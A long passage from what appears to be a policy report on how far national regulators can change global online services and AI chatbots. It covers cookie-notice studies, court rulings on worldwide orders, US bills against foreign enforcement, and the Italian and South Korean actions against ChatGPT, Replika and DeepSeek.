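*The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues, 2021) found that a website's national address, such as .fr or .nl, predicted whether it showed a cookie notice far better than the visitor's location did. The team opened 1,543 popular websites in January 2019 through VPN connections in 18 countries. French sites showed a notice in 67% of visits and Portuguese sites in 21%, wherever the visitor was. Dutch notices had a median length of 101 words, against 31 for the whole sample. The team thought that pressure from national regulators might explain such differences. Their detector missed about a fifth of notices, including many full-screen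 Dutch ones, so the national figures are rough.

Websites apparently followed the rules of their main audience and showed the result to everyone. The exception was .com sites, where the odds of seeing a notice were about twice as high for visitors inside the EU. Dutch guidance could shape Dutch sites, even for foreign visitors, because most of those sites' readers were Dutch. This pattern is discouraging for a small country that wants to influence a global provider, because no small country is the main audience of ChatGPT or Claude.

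More recent measurements show that internationally popular sites track visitors very differently depending on where they are. In *RegTrack*, Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026) loaded the same 743 sites at the same time from eight places and counted the advertising and tracking domains each site contacted. Before the visitor clicked on anything, the average site contacted 9.3 of these domains when opened in France and 48.5 when opened in Ohio. After the visitor accepted all cookies, the figures were 33.9 and 56.2. The visitor's location mattered much more than the server's. The lists used to identify trackers contain mistakes, but the same mistakes affect both places and could hardly explain the fivefold gap before any click.

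Other privacy laws have had less visible effect than the GDPR. *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023), which compared cookies from several locations, found that the GDPR reduced tracking cookies but detected no effect from the privacy laws of Brazil and California. The study looked only at cookies, so those laws may have changed other things. Still, Brazil and California are both sizable markets, and a law that barely changes what companies do where it applies is unlikely to change what they do elsewhere.

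### Apps and sites that shut users out

Phone apps also vary by country. *A Large-scale Investigation into Geodifferences in Mobile Apps* (Kumar, Virkud and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,684 popular apps from Google's app store in 26 countries. Of these, 3,672 (65%) were unavailable in at least one of the countries, according to Popular Science's *App privacy depends a lot on where you were when you downloaded*. Governments had requested some of the removals, but developers had made many of the differences themselves. Some developers gave users in different countries different settings and disclosures, which left certain users less secure.

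Law is only one possible reason an app is missing from a country. *Exploring Hidden Geographic Disparities in Android Apps* (2025) also found many apps that exist in a single country, and linked the variation partly to culture and local markets. Regulation therefore kept at most 65% of these apps out of a country, and probably far fewer.

Website owners can easily block visitors from an entire country. Many use content delivery networks, companies such as Cloudflare that keep copies of a site on servers around the world and can refuse visitors by location. *Why E.T. Can't Phone Home* (2024) reports that McDonald and colleagues examined 177 countries in 2018 and found geofencing, which this literature calls geoblocking, on large networks of this kind for nearly all of them. Sites may block countries because of sanctions, fraud or licensing as well as regulation.

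When the GDPR took effect, some American newspapers, including the Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, showed European visitors a notice of unavailability instead of the news. The EU is one of the richest markets, but American regional papers earn very little there, so to these publishers it was a small jurisdiction. The New York Times kept its European readers but stopped using advertising exchanges in Europe, according to a report that van Eijk and colleagues cite.

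Measurement studies tend to undercount sites that withdraw from a regulated territory. Prasad and colleagues excluded 26% of their original sites because the pages didn't load reliably in at least one of their set-ups, often due to geoblocking or bot checks. Peukert and colleagues collected their main dataset from California, so it could not show whether a site blocked visitors from Europe.

### Testing an AI model in the same way

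None of these studies tested an AI model's answers. They support a rough expectation that a company facing a new privacy rule will usually apply the costly parts only to the people the rule covers, but they can't show how one order from a small regulator would affect a chatbot. The GDPR protects nearly 450 million people and carries very large fines, so its modest spillover is probably more than a small country could achieve with a similar rule. But model weights are harder to vary by country than a privacy policy, and a count of companies can mislead when a few providers serve most users. Frankenreiter points out that four of the five biggest online services chose uniform terms.

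Researchers could test a chatbot's safety settings much as Prasad and colleagues tested websites. They would open accounts in several countries, with local connections and phone numbers, and send the same requests in the same language at the same time. Some requests would concern the subject of the regulator's order, and others would be unrelated, to reveal changes that came from a new release of the model. Because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, they would need about 400 answers from each country to reliably detect a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%. They should also send the requests through the developer interface, which gives business customers the model without the chat app's instructions.

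If refusals of the targeted requests rise from 40% to 80% in the country that acted and from 40% to 45% everywhere else, the provider has made a national change, and the five-point rise common to all countries may come from a new release. If refusals rise to 80% in every country's app but stay at 40% through the developer interface, the most likely explanation is a worldwide filter or instruction in the app. A rise in every country through both the app and the developer interface would suggest a change to the model's weights, although a filter covering both could look the same from outside.

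The measurements have to start before the order, but outsiders seldom know when one is coming. A standing panel that repeated the test every month would solve this problem. Each round, covering eight countries, two kinds of request and both routes to the model, would take about 13,000 short answers, which even a small data-protection authority could afford.

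## Court rulings on orders with worldwide reach

An authority can try ordering a company to change its product everywhere, rather than relying on the company to find a global change convenient. Disputes over such orders tend to mix up three legal questions. The first is whether the authority may demand a change for people outside its territory. The second is whether it can collect a penalty if the company refuses, which may depend on a court in another country. The third is whether it may order a change for its own residents only, knowing that the company may find it easier to make the change for everyone. The leading cases concern auctions, search results, social media posts and cloud storage, but the same questions arise for AI models.

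### Yahoo's auctions

In 2000, two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF, sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia for sale on its auction site. French law makes it a crime to display such objects for sale. The complaint was about yahoo.com, since Yahoo already tried to keep its French site within the law, as Out-Law News explains.

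Yahoo argued that it couldn't tell which visitors were French. The court appointed three experts, who estimated that Yahoo could recognise about 70% of French users from their IP addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked visitors to declare their nationality. In November 2000, the court ordered Yahoo to block French users' access to the items or pay 100,000 francs a day, but it did not require Yahoo to remove the auctions for anyone else.

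In early January 2001, Yahoo banned items associated with racist groups from its auctions worldwide. A law-review note, *Yahoo! v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme* (2006), reports that Yahoo said the decision was entirely independent of the French orders. The timing makes that hard to believe fully. Yahoo also had a reason to deny a connection, because it had just gone to an American court to argue that French judges had no power over its American site. But Jewish organisations in the United States had also been pressing Yahoo, so the French orders were probably only part of the cause.

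Yahoo had filed its American suit in December 2000, asking a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable. It won in 2001 on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. An appeals panel reversed that ruling in 2004, holding that Yahoo had to wait until the French groups came to the United States to enforce the judgment, Out-Law News reports. A larger bench dismissed the case in 2006 by six votes to five. Three of the six thought the dispute was not ready for a decision, and the other three thought the court had no jurisdiction over the French groups, according to *Internet jurisdiction again* (2006). In passages quoted in EDRi's *French anti-hate groups win case against Yahoo* (2006), the judges thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could impose the French penalty on Yahoo's American operations. Yahoo had changed its product worldwide after a local order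 that nobody was likely to enforce in the United States.

### Google and a worldwide order from British Columbia

Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused its distributor Datalink of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to build a competing product. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online. Google agreed to remove 345 of Datalink's pages from google.ca, but Datalink moved its listings to new pages, and buyers could still find the old ones through Google's other national sites. The provincial court therefore ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results worldwide.

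The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in June 2017 by seven votes to two. Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds global injunction* gives the principle that a court may restrain conduct anywhere in the world if the injunction would otherwise be ineffective. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so removing the sites only for Canadians would have left most of the harm in place. *The Internet has no borders* (Winegust, 2017) reports that the majority called Google the "determinative player" in that harm and considered the burden on it "minimal to non-existent".

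Google also raised comity, the respect that one country's courts owe to the laws of others. The majority replied that most countries would probably also object to selling stolen intellectual property, and that Google could ask for a change to the order if obeying it meant breaking a foreign law. The two dissenting judges, Côté and Rowe, thought that the order was permanent in effect, that Google had done nothing wrong, and that there was little evidence the order would work.

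At Google's request, a federal court in California ruled in November 2017 that the order was unenforceable in the United States. The court relied on Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. Equustek didn't defend the case. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift the order. That court refused in April 2018 because American law allowed Google to list Datalink's sites but did not require it to. The two rulings are compatible. Equustek couldn't enforce the order in California, but Google still had to obey it or risk contempt of court in Canada, where it had business at stake.

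### The EU's top court leaves the choice to national law

In the EU, people can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name. In 2015 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, told Google to apply these removals to every version of its search engine worldwide. Google offered instead to hide the results from anyone searching in the requester's country of residence, whichever version they used. CNIL considered this insufficient and in 2016 fined Google 100,000 euros.

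The EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2019 that EU law required Google to remove the results only from the versions of its search engine for EU member states. Google also had to prevent people in the EU from reaching the results through other versions, or at least seriously discourage them. The judges reasoned that many countries have no right to have results removed, that countries balance privacy against access to information differently, and that nothing in the legislation showed that EU lawmakers meant to settle that balance for the rest of the world. But EU law didn't forbid worldwide removal, the court added, so a national authority could still order it after weighing the rights involved under national standards. France's highest administrative court annulled CNIL's fine in March 2020 because no French law gave CNIL the power to order worldwide removal. Google continued to limit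 removals by location.

Nine days after the Google judgment, the same court ruled in a case brought by Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician who wanted Facebook to delete a post calling her a "corrupt oaf" and a "lousy traitor", along with copies of it. After an Austrian court granted an interim order, Facebook blocked the post only in Austria. The EU court held that the bloc's e-commerce law allowed national courts to order the removal of identical posts and posts with essentially the same message. It said these orders could apply worldwide "within the framework of the relevant international law", but did not specify what that framework permits.

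The two judgments agree that EU law neither requires nor forbids worldwide orders, though they are often presented as opposites. A small member state therefore needs a basis in national law to issue such an order, which CNIL turned out not to have.

### When geoblocking is enough

In April 2024, an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed service in Sydney. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the video. X blocked them for users in Australia. The Commissioner replied that Australians could still watch with a VPN, and obtained a temporary court order requiring X to hide the posts from everyone. X left them visible abroad, and the Commissioner's lawyers told the court that X was disobeying the order.

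On 13 May, Justice Kennett of Australia's Federal Court refused to extend the order. The Online Safety Act requires a company to take "all reasonable steps" to remove material, and he held that worldwide removal was not a reasonable step. It would let an Australian official decide what people in every other country could see, contrary to comity, and American courts would be unlikely to enforce the order. The Commissioner had a good textual argument, because the Act treats material as removed only when no user in Australia can reach it, and that includes users with a VPN. The Commissioner dropped the case in June.

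The ruling covered only a temporary order, so it doesn't settle the law, but it shows a court accepting that some people will get around a geofence and still considering it sufficient. The EU court's phrase "seriously discourage" implies a similar tolerance. The Canadian judges were less tolerant, but in Equustek foreign customers were buying the goods, and no geofence around Canada could have stopped them.

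### Apple's encrypted backups

Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. When a user turns it on, only their devices hold the encryption keys for their backups, photos and most other files, so Apple can't read those files even if it receives a warrant. Without ADP, Apple holds the keys and can hand over the data.

In January 2025 the British Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order that obliges a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. According to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice covered iCloud users worldwide. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, these notices can require action outside the United Kingdom, so the government had a clearer basis for a worldwide demand than CNIL or the Australian regulator.

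Apple withdrew ADP from the United Kingdom in February and kept it elsewhere. Computer Weekly describes this as a refusal to comply, whereas Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied. Which is right depends on the notice's scope. Removing ADP in the UK doesn't open the accounts of users elsewhere, so it couldn't satisfy a worldwide demand, but it would largely satisfy one limited to British users.

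The Home Office then narrowed its demand, apparently because of pressure from Washington. President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026), the British court for such cases, later collected the public record. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted a British official who said the matter was annoying the vice-president and the Home Office would have to back down. On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had "agreed to drop" its demand for access to Americans' data. But in September the Home Office issued a new notice, reportedly for British users only, and British officials told the *Financial Times* that the Americans were no longer pressing them to rescind it. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge because circumstances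 had changed.

Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, which officials had refused to confirm for almost two years. It kept the contents secret and did not decide whether the notice is lawful. The parties are aiming for a full hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027. According to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), as of 21 November new British users still couldn't turn ADP on. Those who already had it would eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had set no deadline. According to Apple's support page, the feature remained available everywhere else.

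Britain is much larger than most countries, but its demand for worldwide reach led to a change only in Britain. Apple would have risked its customers' trust in every market by weakening encryption worldwide, while it stood to lose fairly little by switching off a setting in one country. American officials helped protect Americans, but British users still lost the feature.

### For and against worldwide orders

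The case for a worldwide order is strongest when a local order can't work, as with fraud or attacks from abroad. Proponents can also argue that deleting one item everywhere is a small burden for a large company, and that a company that profits from users in a country should expect to deal with that country's courts.

However, a worldwide order imposes one country's law on people who had no vote on it and were usually not represented in court. If Canada may order a search result removed for Americans, it is hard to explain why a government that bans criticism of its leaders may not do the same. A company subject to all such orders would have to apply the most restrictive rule on every subject. Orders may also conflict, with one country requiring what another forbids.

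The Canadian court's safeguard only partly addresses this. It lets the company return to court if obeying the order would break a foreign law, but it does much less for foreign readers who were free to see the material and whom the company has no duty to represent.

The objection is weaker when most countries already prohibit the conduct. Few governments would object to a demand that chatbots everywhere refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, and such a demand resembles the order against Datalink. A demand about how chatbots discuss a war or a religion is more like the Australian case. But an order against a model is less precise than an order against a web page. A court can name 65 posts, but retraining a model to refuse one kind of request may also make it refuse harmless ones in every country.

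### Collecting a fine abroad

A court or regulator may have the power to order a worldwide change but no way to penalize a foreign company that refuses. Courts generally don't collect fines for other governments. The British regulator Ofcom has had this problem with 4chan, an American message board that has no staff or property in Britain. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for withholding information, plus daily penalties, and another £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for failing to check ages before showing pornography.

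The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington to stop the enforcement. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit in September 2026 because foreign government bodies are normally immune from suits in American courts and Ofcom was acting as a regulator, not a business. He objected that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). A Florida court had taken a similar view in February 2025, when it declined to block a Brazilian judge's orders against the video site Rumble because nobody had yet tried to enforce them in the United States.

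U.S. law may offer strong protection against foreign penalties. In passages quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), Judge Contreras noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties whether or not they violate it. Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, treats this as a final victory, but the judge didn't decide whether Ofcom's fines were enforceable.

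Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines imposed under the Online Safety Act, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites had blocked British users and three carried on unchanged. Byrne says that only four of the roughly 200 American platforms that received Ofcom's demands refused them, and that all four are his clients. He has an interest in making Ofcom look threatening, and the platforms that didn't refuse may not have complied, but the figure suggests that many companies take a regulator seriously even when it would struggle to collect fines.

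Regulators have more leverage over large companies with offices, staff and money in the country. Meta, TikTok and X challenged Ofcom's demands for data in the High Court in London and lost in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). The leading AI providers are in a similar position to Meta in Britain, but are closer to 4chan's position in countries where they have no office. Even there, a provider that sells subscriptions or hopes for government contracts could lose that business.

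### American bills against foreign orders

American politicians are trying to make foreign orders harder to enforce. The GRANITE Act, which Representative Michael Rulli introduced in August 2026, would bar state and federal courts from enforcing any foreign judgment, fine or order based on a "foreign censorship law". R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), a supporter's account, says the bill would also remove the immunity that defeated 4chan's suit. The target of a foreign order could then sue the foreign authority, but could win only a declaration that the order is unenforceable in the United States. A Wyoming bill went further, offering damages of $1 million per violation or 10% of the defendant's American revenue. Nagrath's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) points out that real protection requires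 Congress to act, because federal law governs sovereign immunity.

The bill has a precedent in the SPEECH Act of 2010, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that do not meet First Amendment standards. The HOMEFRONT Act, a similar bill from September 2026, would also let Americans challenge foreign penalties in federal court. The No Censors on our Shores Act, which a House committee approved in 2025, targets the officials themselves. CongressDocket's *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025* summarises it as barring or deporting foreigners involved in conduct that would have violated the First Amendment in the United States.

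Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Their Republican sponsors will then be in the minority, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But members of both parties have resisted foreign orders. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, joined the Republican sponsor of the HOMEFRONT Act in asking the British tribunal for more openness in the Apple case.

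Even if the GRANITE Act passed, it would protect small platforms more than large ones. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, notes that most big social media companies have European subsidiaries, often in Ireland, which EU authorities can fine without help from an American court. The bill also wouldn't stop a company from changing its worldwide rules to keep access to Europe. For AI providers, the bill's protection would depend largely on whether a court regarded a chatbot's answers as expression. An order restricting a model's answers might qualify as censorship, but an order to secure its weights against theft probably wouldn't.

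### Local orders that companies apply everywhere

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by demanding protection only for people in its own territory and leaving the method to the company. The French court did this with Yahoo, and Italy's data-protection authority did it in 2023 when it told OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Such an order doesn't govern what people in other countries see. If the company then chooses to change the product for everyone, a court has little reason to interfere on grounds of comity. But the regulator can't control whether the change applies worldwide, because the company may comply with a filter for one country.

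Critics object to worldwide effects even when nobody ordered them. NetChoice, an American industry group, argues that platforms censor themselves in advance to avoid foreign judgments, and that this affects people far outside the country concerned. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, gave companies a reason to resist foreign demands when he warned Apple, Google, Meta and others that they might violate American consumer-protection law if they censored Americans or weakened their encryption to satisfy a foreign government.

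The warning makes worldwide changes riskier for a provider, especially one that admits to following a foreign order. The provider can reduce that risk by presenting the change as its own policy, as Yahoo did in 2001, because the foreign regulator's influence is then harder to prove.

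## Enforcement against chatbots in Italy and South Korea

In the spring of 2023, an order from Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, led OpenAI to change ChatGPT, though the order protected only people in Italy. OpenAI made some changes only for Italians, some for all Europeans and at least one for everybody. The Garante later published much of what OpenAI had told it, so outsiders can see fairly well which changes spread and why. But Italy was enforcing EU law, so a small country outside the EU couldn't count on the same result.

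### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers, including up to 440 Italians. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry that soon went well beyond the bug. The decision that ended the inquiry, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), gives the fullest account. The Garante suspected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, had no legal basis for training its models on it, and let ChatGPT make false statements about real people. OpenAI also did nothing to check ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

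On 30 March, the Garante's president used an urgent procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the Garante announced the order the next day. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI shut out Italian users itself and told the Garante it was ready to cooperate. No Italian network operator had to block access. OpenAI had about 1.8 million monthly users in Italy that March, when outside estimates put the worldwide total at 100 million or more, so it could have survived losing them.

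OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and the company followed up with a letter of commitments. On 11 April, the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, which the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out as nine demands. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT;
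- give non-users a way to object to this;
- give users an easy way to keep their own conversations out of training;
- let people correct false statements about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased;
- show users the notice before they signed up;
- justify training on users' data by consent or "legitimate interest", a ground that requires weighing the company's interests against people's rights, and not by its contract with users;
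- ask everyone connecting from Italy for their age and turn minors away;
- submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start carrying it out by 30 September;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante.

The Garante set a deadline of 30 April for everything except the last two items. It asked OpenAI to provide the tools for objecting and correcting "at least" to people connecting from Italy, which it had clear authority to demand, and left OpenAI to decide whether to offer them to anyone else.

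ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, although OpenAI had not accepted every demand. OpenAI said that correcting false statements was technically impossible for now and offered erasure instead. The Garante's demand about legal basis concerned only training, for which OpenAI cited legitimate interest. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Italy's Data Protection Agency Lifts Ban on ChatGPT* lists this demand as unmet because OpenAI still cited its contract with users, but OpenAI cited that contract for providing the service.

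### Where each change applied

| Change | Who got it | What kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "Welcome back" notice with an age question | Italy | Interface |
| Age checks by an outside company | Italy | Account rules |
| Form for objecting to training or requesting erasure, open to non-users | Europe | Data rights |
| New privacy notice and a page about training | Anyone visiting the website | Notices |
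| Switch for turning off chat history and training | All users | Settings |

The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) describes the "welcome back" box that OpenAI showed to visitors with Italian IP addresses. Users had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's permission. This check was looser than the order, which told OpenAI to exclude minors, but the Garante later counted it in OpenAI's favour.

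The stricter age checks also applied only in Italy. In September 2023, OpenAI told the Garante that it had hired Yoti, an age-verification company. Users could have Yoti estimate their age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or scan an identity document. Yoti passed on only the result, so OpenAI never saw the photo or the document. OpenAI later added a credit-card check. Its privacy risk assessment of the system covered only users in Italy.

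OpenAI had clear reasons not to extend the checks to other countries. Yoti has to check every user, so the cost grows with the number of users, and many people would rather leave than photograph their passport to use a chatbot. This made the extra cost elsewhere (*e* in the earlier comparison) high, while limiting the checks to Italy took little more than an IP lookup.

The objection form was cheaper, and OpenAI offered it across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. People in every EU country already had a legal right to object. Offering the form only to Italians would have invited the same order from the French or Spanish authority, both of which had begun to look into ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't extend the right to Americans, who had no such right under federal law.

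*ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported that the new notices were English-language web pages. Anyone in the world could read them, but reading them did not give Americans the right to object. Similarly, Pinterest's single privacy policy gave certain rights only to Europeans.

### Did Italy cause the worldwide change?

OpenAI introduced the chat-history switch for all users on 25 April, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy (*New ways to manage your data in ChatGPT*). OpenAI did not train on conversations held with history turned off, but still stored them for 30 days to check for abuse. The switch closely matched the Garante's demand for an easy way to keep conversations out of training, which OpenAI had to meet by the end of that week.

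Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said the feature came from a months-long effort to give users more control and not from the ban (Reuters story carried in The Star, *OpenAI rolls out 'incognito mode' on ChatGPT*, 2023).

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI says that from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, users could keep their conversations out of training by writing to customer support. In February 2023, a month before the bug, OpenAI replaced this process with an online form. A switch in the settings was the obvious next step, and OpenAI announced it as an easier version of the existing process.

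At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI gave the Garante more credit. It said that the Garante's advice had helped it improve how its models handle personal data, and that measures adopted after the Garante stepped in had become part of how the company operated. This doesn't contradict Murati, who was talking about one feature. But OpenAI's interests had also changed. In 2023, it had reason to avoid suggesting to other governments that bans work, and in 2024 it was hoping for a smaller fine.

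The most likely explanation is that OpenAI would have built the switch anyway and the Italian deadline made it do so sooner, perhaps by a few weeks. OpenAI was also under pressure from Canada, whose privacy commissioner had opened an investigation in early April.

The evidence of Italian influence is much stronger for the European form. OpenAI confirmed at the hearing that non-users of ChatGPT originally had no way to object to training, and that it created one after the Garante acted. The form also matched a specific demand in the order. So the change that Italy most clearly caused outside its borders applied only in Europe.

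Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) gives regulators more credit, arguing that the Garante forced concrete changes to a product used by hundreds of millions, that the wider European investigations helped push OpenAI to establish itself in the EU, and that none of this would have happened voluntarily. This overstates their influence, because the age checks covered only Italians, users could already opt out of training, and OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. The investigations may still have affected how much responsibility OpenAI gave that subsidiary, and how soon.

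### The model's answers

These changes affected who could use ChatGPT, what OpenAI told users and what it did with their data. The service ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both before and after the ban, so adults in Italy had no reason to expect safer answers in May than in March.

The demand about false statements came closest to changing the model itself. OpenAI told the Garante that when people reported errors about themselves, it tried to correct the model through further training. If that failed, it filtered the person's details out of ChatGPT's answers. It also said it left erased data out of the training of future models. Both the correction and the filter could apply worldwide, since users everywhere share the same weights and OpenAI has little reason to filter out a false statement about an Italian only in Italy. But these remedies fix errors about one person at a time and don't make the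 model less likely to produce false statements about others. The Garante called OpenAI's measures on accuracy partial.

OpenAI also described ways of limiting personal data in training, such as leaving out websites that mainly collect personal information. The Garante treated these measures as a mitigating factor when it set the fine. They would affect every user, but OpenAI said it had adopted many of them before the ban, some as early as the training of GPT-3. OpenAI had an interest in claiming early dates, because it was accused of doing too little before 30 March 2023. If those dates are right, Italy's enforcement did not cause the earlier measures.

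### The fine and what the court did with it

The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros, or 1.58% of its worldwide turnover in 2023, in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. It was the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

Nine million euros of the 15 million euro fine was for the lack of a documented legal basis, the poor notices and the absence of age checks. Another 320,000 euros was for failing to report the March 2023 bug to the Garante. The remaining 5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for running the information campaign without first agreeing its content with the Garante. OpenAI had placed an interview with Murati in *La Repubblica* and bought space in two newspapers. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. Neither the fine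 nor the order required OpenAI to change how ChatGPT answered questions.

OpenAI appealed. In March 2025, a court in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the court annulled the whole decision, including the requirement to run a new campaign, according to OpenAI's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini. The court published its reasons in May.

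PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the court overturned the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland's authority took the lead on OpenAI in February 2024, when the company's Irish subsidiary became its European base, and under EU rules a pending case then moves to the new lead authority. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, argued that it kept jurisdiction over violations that had ended by that date. The court disagreed because judges would then have to examine the violations to determine which authority could investigate them. Other European authorities with open ChatGPT cases had sent them to Ireland.

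The annulment did not affect the orders of March and April 2023, which the Garante issued while OpenAI had no base in the EU and any national authority could act against it. Within six months, those orders had produced every change in the table except the chat-history switch, which they probably only sped up. The fine took twenty months and did not change the product. OpenAI has since come under Irish supervision, so Italy probably could not force more changes from the company with a similar privacy order. It might still be able to do so with a new provider that has no base in the EU yet.

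### Replika's worldwide filter

On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante ordered Luka, the American developer of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data. Replika is an app in which people talk to an AI friend or partner. The Garante objected that the app had no real age check, gave minors sexual replies and could harm emotionally fragile people.

Within days, users in the United States and elsewhere found that their Replikas refused erotic conversation, which Luka had sold to subscribers. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, described the change as new safety measures and filters, and said Replika had never been meant as an erotic product. Many users were distressed because it felt as if a partner had turned cold. In late March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before 1 February.

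Unlike anything in the ChatGPT case, this was a large and sudden change in what a chatbot would say, and it affected users everywhere. It is less certain that Italy caused it. The order didn't require a worldwide filter, and Luka could have blocked users in Italy, as OpenAI did in March. The press was also putting pressure on Luka. In January, Samantha Cole reported in Vice that users were complaining of unwanted sexual advances from the chatbot. The cut-off date of 1 February, one day before the order, could mean that Luka had already planned the change, but Luka may also have chosen the date afterwards for convenience.

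The filter was also poorly matched to the Garante's main concern, children in Italy, because it took erotic conversation away from adults in every country. Once Luka restored the feature for older accounts, children's protection again depended on whether the account holder was really an adult.

In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka 5 million euros for lacking a legal basis, giving inadequate notices and failing to check users' ages. Luka had introduced an age check by then, but the Garante's tests found it still deficient. Luka had changed the chatbot's behaviour worldwide within days, but after two years it had not fully met one of the Garante's actual demands.

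### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Chinese company DeepSeek's free chatbot app topped the download charts in January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

According to PPC Land (2026), DeepSeek had voluntarily removed its app from the Italian stores the day before. The ban was still in force in March 2026, and Cross-Border Data Forum describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from Italy. That description fits only the app stores, because Italy's competition authority was then having DeepSeek add Italian warnings to its website for Italian visitors. The privacy order did not change the model.

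DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea. The country's Personal Information Protection Commission also questioned the company at the end of January. DeepSeek appointed a representative there and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law. On the commission's advice, it suspended new downloads of the app on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed up.

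In April, the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission told it to delete those it had already sent and to publish its privacy policy in Korean. During the inquiry, DeepSeek also let users opt out of having their prompts used for training and added a check for children under 14. Downloads resumed on 28 April, with a privacy policy that included a section for South Korea.

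The special section and the Korean text could hardly affect anyone outside South Korea. DeepSeek could easily have applied the training opt-out and the end of the prompt transfers to all its users, but both concern what happens to users' words after they type them. The commission did not ask for a model that was harder to misuse or that made fewer mistakes.

DeepSeek may have responded differently to the two regulators because the Korean commission was gentler. It let DeepSeek suspend downloads itself, allowed existing users to keep using the app and explained how the app could return. Italy's Garante imposed a ban two days after questioning the company, although DeepSeek's answer had left little to negotiate.

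DeepSeek also had more to concede in Italy than in South Korea. If it had accepted the Garante's authority, it would have conceded that the GDPR, including its limits on sending personal data to China, applied to its service in every EU country. A concession to South Korea committed it only there. EU membership had increased Italy's leverage over OpenAI, which wanted to stay in Europe, but may have reduced its leverage over DeepSeek, which could not satisfy the Garante without taking on obligations across the bloc. This is a guess, because DeepSeek has not explained its reasoning.

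### Binding commitments on false answers

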